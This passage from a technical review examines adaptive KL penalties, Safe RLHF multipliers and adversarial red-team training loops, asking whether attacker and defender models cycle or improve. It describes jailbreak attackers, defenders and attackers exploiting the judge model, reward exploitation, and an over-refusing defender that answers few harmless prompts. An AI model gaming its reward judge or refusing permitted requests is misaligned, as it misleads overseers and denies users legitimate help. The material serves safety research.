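A stale reading makes the overshoot larger. If the controller uses the KL from just before the latest policy update, the 44% becomes 52%.

The start of training is a harder test, because KL begins at zero and the error stays at its clipped limit for many updates. Suppose the target is 6, β starts at the right value, and each update closes 5% of the gap in average reward (which for small gaps is the same model as above). The rule cuts β by 2% per update while the policy is still catching up, and β falls to 61% of the right value. KL passes the target, peaks at 9.4 around update 42, and drops to about 5 around update 84. With β fixed, KL would have risen smoothly to 6. Clipping the error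 slows this windup but doesn't prevent it. Holding β fixed until KL first nears the target would avoid it, provided the starting β is roughly right.

The adaptive rule is useful when the developer doesn't know the right β, but can only do harm otherwise. The percentages are illustrative, because real policies don't follow a one-line equation and real scores don't form a perfect bell curve. The dependence on g/K is more likely to hold in real training, where it would mean that a controller is safe if it adjusts slowly compared with the policy it controls.

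### The doubling rule can jump over its own target

The rule of Schulman and colleagues doubles β when KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it when KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. They measure KL from the previous policy, so it starts from zero at each update and there is little lag to cause a slow swing. But KL can still jump back and forth across the acceptable band. In the toy model, halving β quadruples KL, while the top of the band is only 2.25 times the bottom. If KL is 0.6 times the target, the rule halves β and KL rises to 2.4 times the target. The rule then doubles β, KL returns to 0.6 times the target, and the cycle repeats forever. About 41% of starting values of β (evenly spread in ln β) lead to such a cycle.

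Schulman and colleagues did not see this behavior. They report that KL was rarely far from the target, that β adjusted quickly, and that the factors 1.5 and 2 mattered little. A likely reason is that their policy took a limited number of gradient steps per update and never reached the optimum for its β. As long as halving β raises KL by a factor of less than 2.25, a single adjustment can't move KL from one side of the target band to the other.

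"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared fixed and adaptive penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. It scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Fixed penalties scored 0.62 to 0.72, adaptive penalties scored 0.68 to 0.74, and clipping the change in each action's probability scored up to 0.82. Training without penalties or clipping scored −0.39. Adapting the penalty's weight, β, was barely better than using a well-chosen constant, though the developer no longer had to choose the constant.

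### What a KL penalty does and doesn't stabilise

Experiments on language models mostly compare training with a penalty to training without one. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained a model to continue film reviews positively, adapting the penalty's weight β by Ziegler's rule. When they removed the penalty, the model easily reached a high reward, but its text became less natural as measured by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model.

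Too weak a penalty can also lower the reward. With all other settings fixed, Mukobi and colleagues' RLHF runs ended with a reward of −2.86 at β = 0, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. They attribute the poor results at low β to training instability. In their wider sweeps, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged with an exploding loss. These runs used a fixed coefficient in place of an earlier recipe's adaptive one, so an adaptive controller did not cause the divergence. A diverging run is therefore not evidence against adaptive enforcers.

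Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, isolated what the reference model contributes. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and uses no reference model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable, but every model with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised, meaning its reward rose while its summaries got worse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at all six bonus strengths even when the learning rate was a twentieth of that.

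They attribute the difference to a restoring force. As the policy drifts, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus rewards the policy more for making its own replies improbable. Limiting the size of each update did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from drifting, even when they restricted changes in probability to one part in 10,000. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be chance, but the contrast between the two objectives is large.

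Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Kevin*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write code for graphics processors and rewarded it for correct results and speed. They set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0 to let the model move freely. After about 60 steps, it began to produce repetitive nonsense. Raising β to 0.001 or 0.01 slowed learning and did not improve stability. Dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each reply's length, and capping the size of the gradient, delayed the nonsense until step 100.

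These findings are compatible. A KL penalty counters a steady push towards replies that a reward model overrates. In *Kevin*, the reward came from running the code, and the breakdown responded to changes in how the updates were computed, so a KL penalty had less to correct. *Kevin* also tested only two rather small penalties, and a larger one might have delayed the collapse but hindered learning more.

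### Direct evidence on adaptive control

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) gives the clearest report of something like overshoot. With an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05, reward rose and then began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far from the original that the penalty dominated the reward. This fits the toy model, in which β is too low early on and must later rise to compensate. Training without the penalty reached a higher reward, but at a much higher divergence. The paper describes a single rise and fall, not a repeating cycle.

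An adaptive rule doesn't always hold KL where developers want it, either. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still had to search over starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4, discarding every run that ended with a KL above 20. High KL tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. If the final KL depends on the starting β, the controller has not had time to bring KL to its target, as one would expect in a short run when each update can change β by at most 2%.

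Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, tried a faster controller on an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools, such as one that zooms in. The target was a KL of 0.15 per token (a word or part of a word), within a corridor of 0.10 to 0.20. With e as the error in KL and I as its running total, the rule is

β ← β(1 + 0.30 e + 0.05 I + 0.10 × change in e)

The paper calls this PID control, but the bracket multiplies β, so the terms again add up over time in ln β and their names no longer match what they do. The "proportional" term is integral control of ln β, as in Ziegler's rule. The "derivative" term adds up to the present error, so it supplies proportional damping. The "integral" term sums the accumulated error a second time, which makes swings worse. In the toy model, these gains give growing swings unless the policy closes at least 14% of the gap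 per update, or 16% if the error isn't divided by the target. Zhou's smoothing of the KL readings would raise that threshold further.

The controller seems to have worked in practice. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% over 8,000 updates while the model kept learning during use, without labelled answers. The median KL was 0.16, and 95% of readings were below about 0.19. Part of the reason may be that in this phase Zhou measures KL from a moving average of the policy rather than from a fixed model. When the policy changes more slowly, the average catches up with it, so KL falls even if β stays the same.

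When Zhou removed KL control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This shows that a penalty helps, but not that three terms work better than one or that a changing β works better than a fixed one. Zhou states that PID settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule, but gives no data for the comparison. Zhou also describes the comparisons as sharing the same KL corridor, but the median KL was 0.22, outside that corridor, when the model learned from a majority vote among its own answers. A noisier reward can apparently raise KL more than the controller can correct. Zhou acknowledges that learning during use may oscillate if the data change abruptly.

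### No settled practice

Recent recipes range from no penalty to a three-term controller. *Kevin* set β to 0, following an earlier recipe for training models on code. Çağatan and Akgün kept β fixed within each run, and so did Mukobi and colleagues. Libraries still provide Ziegler's rule, including PyTorch, whose controller appears in the first section, and the toolkit that Ramamurthy and colleagues released. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies instead of using reinforcement learning, but it also has a β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets that β separately for each training example.

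The kind of reward explains some of this variety. If a program can check the answer, a developer may want the model to move far from where it started and may prefer to block cheating directly. Baronio and colleagues, for instance, gave no reward to code that simply called existing library functions. With a learned reward model, developers have more reason to keep the policy near the replies that people judged.

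### A perfect controller can hold the wrong thing steady

Even if β works as intended and keeps the KL divergence at its target throughout training, the policy can still get worse, because many policies have the same divergence and the reward model may score a bad one higher than a good one. This failure, called reward exploitation, can happen without oscillation, and better damping doesn't prevent it.

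Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model while being no more useful than it. Suppose the original model produces a certain glitch once in a million replies, and the reward model scores it at 1,000. A policy that produces the glitch 1% of the time gains about 10 in average reward, but its KL divergence is only 0.08, far below a target of 6.

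Kwa and colleagues consider a controller that holds KL divergence at a target. They argue that once the reward is already large, the policy gains most by making its rare exploits more extreme and accepting lower quality in its ordinary replies to offset the extra divergence. They expect the true benefit to end up near zero, but their argument rests on a toy model, not a theorem.

Kwa and colleagues' measurements are more reassuring, because the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. In one of these models, a search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since producing the best result 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by only roughly 0.02. If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty does lead to better replies. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent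 in practice, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

Even with light tails, the right KL target is uncertain. Çağatan and Akgün found that KL levels that accompanied severe over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model did no immediate harm in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. An adaptive rule replaces the choice of β with the choice of a target, and a target that suits one model may not suit another.

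*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives an upper bound on the damage from reward-model error. The bound multiplies the reward model's typical error on its training data by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from those data. In the bell-curve model, if the original model wrote the replies in those data, the factor is e^KL, or 2.7 at a KL of 1 and about 400 at a KL of 6. The actual damage may be smaller than the bound, but a KL target that looks moderate can guarantee little.

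Trainers estimate KL divergence from samples by averaging the log-ratio of each reply's new and old probabilities, and they often clip extreme values. Suppose half the policy's replies have a log-ratio of 30 and the clip is at 10. These replies add 15 to the true divergence but only 5 to the estimate. A controller that uses the clipped estimate could hold that estimate at its target while the true divergence grows.

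### A learned multiplier on harm

A KL penalty restrains all change, whether harmful or not. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) introduced a method that penalises harm specifically. People judge separately which of two replies is more helpful and which is less harmful. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. They then train the language model to maximise average reward subject to a limit on average cost, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit.

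Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. The objective is divided by 1 + λ, as in the robot experiments of Stooke and colleagues. If the whole KL penalty belonged to the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), so a λ of 9 would cut it to a tenth of β. A policy under heavy pressure to become safe would then be almost free to drift from the original model. Safe RLHF avoids this by assigning half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost. The total weight is then (β/2 + λβ/2)/(1 + λ), which is β/2 for every λ.

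*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, adjusts the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J_C

where J_C is the average cost, with a limit of zero, and α sets the speed. λ can never reach zero under this rule. But the step is proportional to λ, so a small multiplier recovers slowly. If α is 0.1 and the average cost stays at 0.5 (invented numbers), λ takes about 180 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, and only about 20 to rise from 1 to 10. A long safe stretch can therefore leave the policy almost unpoliced for a while if it turns harmful again. At high λ the steps are large, but the division by 1 + λ limits their effect on the policy.

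Both methods estimate the average cost with a moving average, which reduces noise but delays the estimate. In the spring model, a delay reduces damping. The KL penalty restores damping, as entropy did in the two-armed bandit. It makes the best policy change smoothly as λ changes, instead of flipping between always harmful and never harmful. With a very small β, the change is still almost as abrupt as a flip, but this smoothing may be one reason why multipliers cause less trouble in language models than in robotics.

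*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that after Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, was trained with the method, its distribution of costs on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies had shifted downwards. A cost model measured these costs, so the result would not reveal harmful replies that such a model scores as harmless.

Also in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to limit reward exploitation. When developers add up several reward models, each model's score is a useful guide only up to a certain point, after which higher scores go with worse text. Their constrained form of RLHF gives each reward model its own multiplier to keep its score from passing that point. This directly limits the scores that the policy exploits, whereas a KL target limits them only indirectly.

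There is little clear evidence of sustained oscillation in language models. The closest to a controlled demonstration is the experiment by Li and colleagues on a seven-billion-parameter model, described earlier, which deliberately used large step sizes to destabilise the plain multiplier. The reports on adaptive KL penalties describe a single overshoot, drift or collapse. Cycles could be more common than these reports suggest, because readers could not detect one in a paper that gives only final scores or plots reward without β or λ. RLHF runs are also short and may end before a cycle completes. One full swing takes about 65 updates in the toy model, and *Kevin* trained for 40 steps in its final run.

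### An average limit permits bad replies

A settled multiplier doesn't make every reply safe. If 90% of replies have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is seriously harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a related objection, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen level of confidence. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Such a constraint could rule out the harmful 10% in the example above.

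These guarantees concern cost as the cost model measures it, so a stricter limit on its scores doesn't help with kinds of harm it misses.

### Finding the multiplier without a loop

With a KL penalty, a developer can calculate λ before training starts. For a fixed β, the best policy for any λ is the original model with each reply's probability multiplied by

e^((reward − λ × cost)/β)

and rescaled. The developer samples replies from the original model, scores them once, and looks for the λ at which the reweighted average cost equals the limit. This is an easy search, because the average cost only falls as λ rises. Then the language model trains once against a constant penalty, and there is no second learner for it to circle. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) takes this approach.

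Suppose the original model gives two replies equally often. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has a reward of 0.5 and no cost. With β = 0.5 and a limit of 0.2 on the average cost, the odds of the first reply must be 1 to 4. The formula gives odds of e^((0.5 − λ)/0.5), which equal 1 to 4 when λ is about 1.19.

The calculation becomes unreliable if the final policy is far from the original model, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. In the bell-curve model, N samples have an effective sample size of only about N e^(−2KL). For 10,000 samples, that is about 1,350 at a KL of 1, 25 at a KL of 3, and less than one at a KL of 5. The trained model will also fall somewhat short of the theoretical optimum, so its cost may miss the limit, and a fixed λ can't adjust to correct this. A developer can measure the cost after training and repeat the run with a different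 λ, but this is a very slow feedback loop.

Other methods drop the adaptive multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. If the penalty applies only to cost above the limit, any coefficient larger than λ* is enough in principle, so the developer can safely overestimate λ* instead of finding its exact value. SafeDPO (2025) turns the constrained problem into supervised learning on preference data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates a reply. An error in the trade-off then can't feed back into training, but the model is as unsafe as before for anyone who runs it without the added step.

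## Do red-team loops cycle or improve?

A Lagrange multiplier can only increase the penalty on harms that a cost model already detects, whereas an attacker model searches for new ways to make the defender fail. In each round of a red-team loop, the attacker rewrites a request, such as a harmful question. The defender replies, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the reply to set both models' rewards. Most loops also include harmless requests, which the defender should answer. Training then updates one or both models.

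Ideally, each side's progress forces the other to improve. But two models can also keep beating each other without either getting better.

### Winning every round without improving

Suppose attacks and defences beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker starts with rock, so the defender learns paper. The attacker then learns scissors, and the defender answers with rock. The attacker switches to paper, and the defender to scissors. The attacker then returns to rock, and the loop repeats every six updates. Each update succeeds by its own measure because it beats the opponent's latest version.

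A cross-play test can expose such a loop by playing saved versions of the two models against each other. The table gives the attacker's results.

| | Defender 1 (paper) | Defender 2 (rock) | Defender 3 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (rock) | Loses | Draws | Wins |
| Attacker 2 (scissors) | Wins | Loses | Draws |
| Attacker 3 (paper) | Draws | Wins | Loses |
| Attacker 4 (rock) | Loses | Draws | Wins |

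Attacker 4 beats the latest defender but loses to the oldest one, as Attacker 1 does. If the attackers were improving, their results would get better down every column.

Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, a language model sees the attack before it replies. If it could store a separate reply for every prompt, it could learn each new defence without giving up an old one. Paulus and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that their game has a unique equilibrium. They treat the defender's replies as a table, in which the best reply to each prompt is the same whatever the attacker does.

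Real defenders don't meet the assumptions of the equilibrium argument. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning one defence can weaken another. The defender also sees only the rewritten prompt, while in the argument its reply can depend on the original request. If the attacker words harmful and harmless requests the same way, the defender has to guess which kind it received.

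Suppose a share h of the prompts in some style are harmful, and the defender refuses prompts in that style with probability r. Its error rate, counting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused, is

h(1 − r) + (1 − h)r

With h = ½ + u and r = ½ + v, this equals ½ − 2uv. Apart from the constants, this is the game xy, in which GDA never converges. When the defender refuses most prompts in the style, the attacker gains by using the style for harmless requests. The defender then starts answering these prompts, and the attacker goes back to harmful ones. A KL penalty on each side adds curvature, which damps the cycling.

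### Failures that are not cycles

A defender can lose an old defence while it learns a new one. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to resist a learned attacker's rewrites. Across five kinds of attack not used in training, the model's score for harmful content fell by 43.2% on average. On one benchmark, however, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this rise to a slight weakening of safety training in other languages. The score was still low, but an attacker that kept adapting could exploit such a gap.

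The easiest way for a defender to avoid giving harmful answers is to refuse every prompt. Paulus and colleagues compared their Llama defender with LifelongSA, an earlier system that alternates between training an attacker and a defender. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests, LifelongSA gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the harmful prompts, against 6.4% for the Llama defender. LifelongSA would therefore look better on attack success rate (ASR) alone, but it answered only 11% of the harmless prompts, against 70% for the Llama defender.

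Either side can also exploit the judge. A zero-sum attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, as the first section described. A defender might evade the judge by switching languages. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

An attacker can also cheat by turning a harmful request into a harmless one that the defender is right to answer. *CHASE* discourages this by multiplying two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for how well the reply fulfils the original request. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, but their product is 0.09.

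### A precursor in robotics

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, has the same structure. A controller learns to move a simulated robot while an adversary learns to push it off course, and training alternates between them. In 2020, Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar analysed this method in linear-quadratic control, where the system responds in proportion to each push and penalties are quadratic. They found that alternating updates can make the system unstable if the initial controller is not robust enough.

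A one-number example shows why. Let x be the robot's distance from its target. At each step, the controller removes a share k of this distance and the adversary adds a share l:

x ← (1 − k + l)x

The controller pays x² + (kx)², which the adversary gains, and the adversary pays 4(lx)² for pushing.

With k = 0.2, the robot approaches its target if nobody pushes it. But an adversary with l = 0.2 cancels the controller's correction, so x never shrinks. At every step, the adversary gains 1.04x² and incurs a penalty of 0.16x², so its total net gain grows without limit. With k = 0.62, the adversary would need l = 0.62 to cancel the correction. It would gain 1.38x² per step but incur a penalty of 1.54x², so it has no reason to push that hard.

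*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives a general condition for the best controller. The penalty on the adversary's disturbances must exceed the future loss that a deviation in any direction would cause. Otherwise the adversary can make its disturbances arbitrarily large. Neural network controllers have similar problems. In the tests in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), robust adversarial reinforcement learning either became unstable under adversarial disturbances or had much larger losses than controllers with built-in guarantees.

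A language model's attacker can't drive its reward to infinity in this way when the reward depends on the attack success rate (ASR), which can't exceed 100%. But the starting strengths of the two sides still matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Few attacks then succeed, which leaves little to learn from, so the researchers first train the attacker alone.

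### One model in both roles

Recent systems differ in how many models they train and when they update them.

| System | Models | Updates | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model plays both roles | Both roles together | Zero-sum, plus bonuses for format and for keeping the request's intent |
| AdvGame | Separate attacker and defender | Both together | Not zero-sum |
| AdvGRPO | Separate attacker and defender | Ten steps each, with the other side frozen | Opposed on harmful requests, plus separate rewards for attack quality and helpfulness |
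| GPT-Red | One attacker and many defenders | All together, in the basic design | Typically asymmetric |

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one model as both attacker and defender, which avoids the memory needed for a second model. Paulus and colleagues object that shared weights mix the two goals, so the attacker may start refusing to write attacks, and that a defender able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model and argues that zero-sum rewards stabilise training, because the two roles cannot both raise their rewards at once through a degenerate solution.

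Self-RedTeam's safety theorem, described in the first section, assumes that a bare refusal earns zero reward, but in training the defender earns a bonus for refusing a harmful request. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safe.

In the experiments, the defender did poorly at first and then steadily improved, while the attacker's success fell. The curves are averages of three runs, so they don't rule out cycling. Swings at different times in different runs could cancel out, as they did in Moskovitz and colleagues' walker experiment.

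Tests on unfamiliar attacks are more informative than results during training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on a fixed set of attacks soon became almost perfectly harmless in training, but it still gave harmful answers to 51% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. The rate was 27% after self-play and 74% before either kind of training.

### What mattered in AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame trains an attacker and a defender on pairs of outputs. The attacker writes two versions of a request, the defender writes two replies to each, and a judge picks the better output in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred outputs more likely.

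Both models write these outputs with a moving average of their recent weights. The paper gives a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each update. (The printed formula would keep only 5%, which would hardly smooth anything.)

The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) against the defender, Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, combined here with ready-made attacks, and DAN is a collection of attack prompts written by users.

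| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one output at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| GRPO with a moving average | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

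Removing the moving average did the most damage to the DPO version. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models then overfit to their latest changes. The average may help by smoothing out noise. It probably doesn't help by damping a cycle, because on xy, responding to a moving average of the opponent's position makes the pair spiral outwards, since the average lags behind. AdvGame also returns the averaged model at the end of training, so part of the gain may come from averaging the final weights, as in the GAN experiments of Fiez and Ratliff.

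Training the attacker mattered much less on HarmBench. An attacker that had learned only the required output format produced a defender with an ASR of 5.1%, compared with 4.7% for the full method. The table doesn't report variation across runs, so this difference means little. On WildJailbreak, however, using the format-only attacker doubled the ASR. An adaptive enforcer therefore seems to help most with some kinds of attack, while a fixed one can provide much of the benefit.

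The judge's scoring method mattered more. When the judge scored each output separately instead of comparing outputs, both models earned higher validation rewards, but the defender was less safe on every benchmark. Paulus and colleagues conclude that separate scores are easier to exploit than comparisons. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they see as another possible sign of exploitation. Rising rewards for both models can therefore be a sign that they are exploiting the judge rather than improving.

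### Can GRPO train both sides?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In AdvGame, training with GRPO fluctuated strongly, and the defender's validation reward declined. The moving average that helped DPO made GRPO worse, probably because GRPO needs outputs from the current model. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve GRPO's performance.

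GRPO and DPO also used different judges in the table's comparison. The reported GRPO version used a judge that scored outputs one at a time. With that kind of judge, DPO's HarmBench ASR is 14.1%, close to GRPO's 14.9%, so some of GRPO's disadvantage may come from the judge.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got GRPO to work in AdvGRPO, which trains one side for ten steps while the other stays frozen. Their attacker learns to attack before joint training begins. They also normalise each kind of reward separately so that highly variable rewards, such as attack success, do not outweigh the others. In the run they show, the rewards of a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a 7-billion-parameter defender fluctuated, then converged after about 500 steps.

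They removed each of these features in turn, with three runs per version.

| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 |
| Rewards not normalised separately | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 |
| Sides alternate after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 |
| Attacker not trained in advance | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |

The full method had the lowest averages, but many of the differences are within the spread between runs. Freezing one side for long phases made little difference. Separate normalisation and a trained attacker seem to matter more, mainly because they make bad runs less likely.

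Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every version as stable because the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests. This rules out a defender that refuses everything, but the attack strategies could still have been cycling. These runs also stopped at 300 steps, well before the longer run converged.

The published results don't show whether AdvGame or AdvGRPO is better. With the 14-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO matched AdvGame's 4.7% attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench but had higher rates on WildJailbreak (21.2% against 8.5%) and DAN (24.0% against 10.3%). However, the two papers measured ASR differently. Before adversarial training, the same Qwen model had a HarmBench ASR of 31.6% in one paper and 18.8% in the other.

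### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded only for success has little incentive to find a second approach once one works. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches, which may explain why the defender remained weak against DAN. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices random did not solve the problem. An attacker can vary its wording widely and still use the same strategy.

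*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing with different models. Tava used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and DPO to train a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, against it. Diversity was measured as the average distance between embeddings of attacks on the same request. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, diversity in three runs was 61–63% of the untrained attacker's. In two of those runs, it first rose well above its starting value.

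Attacks also became longer, which tends to reduce the measured distances. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs retained 68–72% of their diversity. The experiment didn't include a frozen defender for comparison, so it doesn't show that training the two models together caused the narrowing.

The defender did not keep up in these runs. The attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. In all three runs, one family of strategies replaced another as the most common among successful attacks and still led at the end. In a cycle, the older family would return, but 24 updates may be too few to show this.

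*Chasing Moving Targets* reports that training both sides had the opposite effect. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, and diversity stayed high throughout training. This result may differ from Tava's because of the training method or the data. Self-RedTeam used 26,000 starting prompts, while Tava reused 96 per run. Hidden reasoning also seems to matter, because self-play without it produced the least diverse attacks.

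Some developers now reward variety directly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) keeps an archive of the attacker's successful strategies and adds a new one only if the existing entries don't cover it. A separate signal encourages the attacker to look for such strategies.

Old attacks are also useful for training the defender. In rock-paper-scissors, a defender that trains against every past attack can't switch entirely to paper, because paper loses to the scissors in its training set. It has to mix its defences, as the average policy does in a zero-sum game. A language model may not need to mix if it can tell the attacks apart. Replaying old attacks then mainly stops it from forgetting. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* includes a form of experience replay, which reuses stored examples in later training.

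Another option is to train the attacker against many defenders. In preliminary OpenAI experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on those models, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

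### Evidence of progress in GPT-Red

The most direct evidence on whether a red-team loop cycles comes from smaller experiments that Wallace and colleagues ran while developing GPT-Red. The defender, a small GPT-5-series model, had to follow its developer's instructions. The attacker, an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, tried to make the defender break them.

The dips in the attacker's success rate described in the first section don't distinguish progress from a cycle, because a rock-paper-scissors cycle would produce them too. The order in which strategies appeared is better evidence. Simple attacks came early, and some of the stronger, more complex ones appeared only later in training. In a cycle, the early strategies would become useful again.

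The defender's robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily. If it had been forgetting old defences that the tests measured, its score should have fallen. Defenders trained against a learning attacker also improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers. AdvGame showed almost no such advantage on HarmBench, perhaps because the benchmark's ready-made attacks were easier to resist.

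Wallace and colleagues also ran a cross-play test, in which later attackers were almost uniformly better than earlier ones at breaking the saved defenders, old and new. If training were cycling as in rock-paper-scissors, each new attacker would do worse than its predecessor against some defenders. The cross-play result and the rise in robustness on separate tests are together good evidence that both sides improved in these experiments.

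The cross-play results are weaker evidence about whether the defender forgets how to resist earlier attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe how attackers improved but not whether each later defender resisted all the earlier attackers. Robustness on separate tests fills this gap only for the kinds of attack those tests include. If the loop cycles over a period longer than the experiment, the results would also look like progress.

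OpenAI also doesn't state how many times it repeated the experiments or whether other runs failed. It reports that attackers trained alone became narrower and did worse against unfamiliar defenders, but gives no data for this. The models and many of the tests are internal to OpenAI, so outside researchers can't repeat the work exactly.

The final GPT-Red run may also have used fixed opponents. The paper describes GPT-Red as training alongside a population of learning defenders, but its account of the final run lists past models, up to GPT-5.5. If those models were frozen, the attacker and defenders could not have cycled during that run. Any loop would then have operated across product generations, because OpenAI used precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2.

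Results across those generations also suggest progress. On one set of scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less often against each newer model tested, starting with GPT-5.3, and succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. On harder tests using attacks, datasets and a domain left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Each generation also changed in other ways, so red-team training may not explain all of the improvement.

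## How can one tell what is wrong with a run, and which fix to try first?

Before changing the training method, an engineer should check the records that the run has already produced, since this takes the least work. However, a chart of those records can make an oscillating run look stable, or make ordinary noise look like a cycle.

### Charts that look settled

Suppose two runs have a cost limit of 200 and differ only in their random seeds. Throughout training, one repeats costs of 280, 200, 120 and 200, while the other repeats 120, 200, 280 and 200. Their average is 200 at every reading, so a chart of the mean is a flat line at the limit. Yet each run exceeds the limit by 80 once in every four readings.

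Error bands may not show this. If ten runs with swings of this size peaked at evenly spaced times, the mean would be flat with a standard error of about 19. With 100 runs, the standard error would be about 6, although every run would still swing by 80 in each direction.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a real example when they trained standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, about 30% of the runs failed, but a band of one standard deviation around the mean missed the failures, and the mean curve followed a path that no individual run took. They recommend plotting every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Both runs in the two-seed example have the same average, so ranking them would be meaningless, but their individual curves would show the swings.

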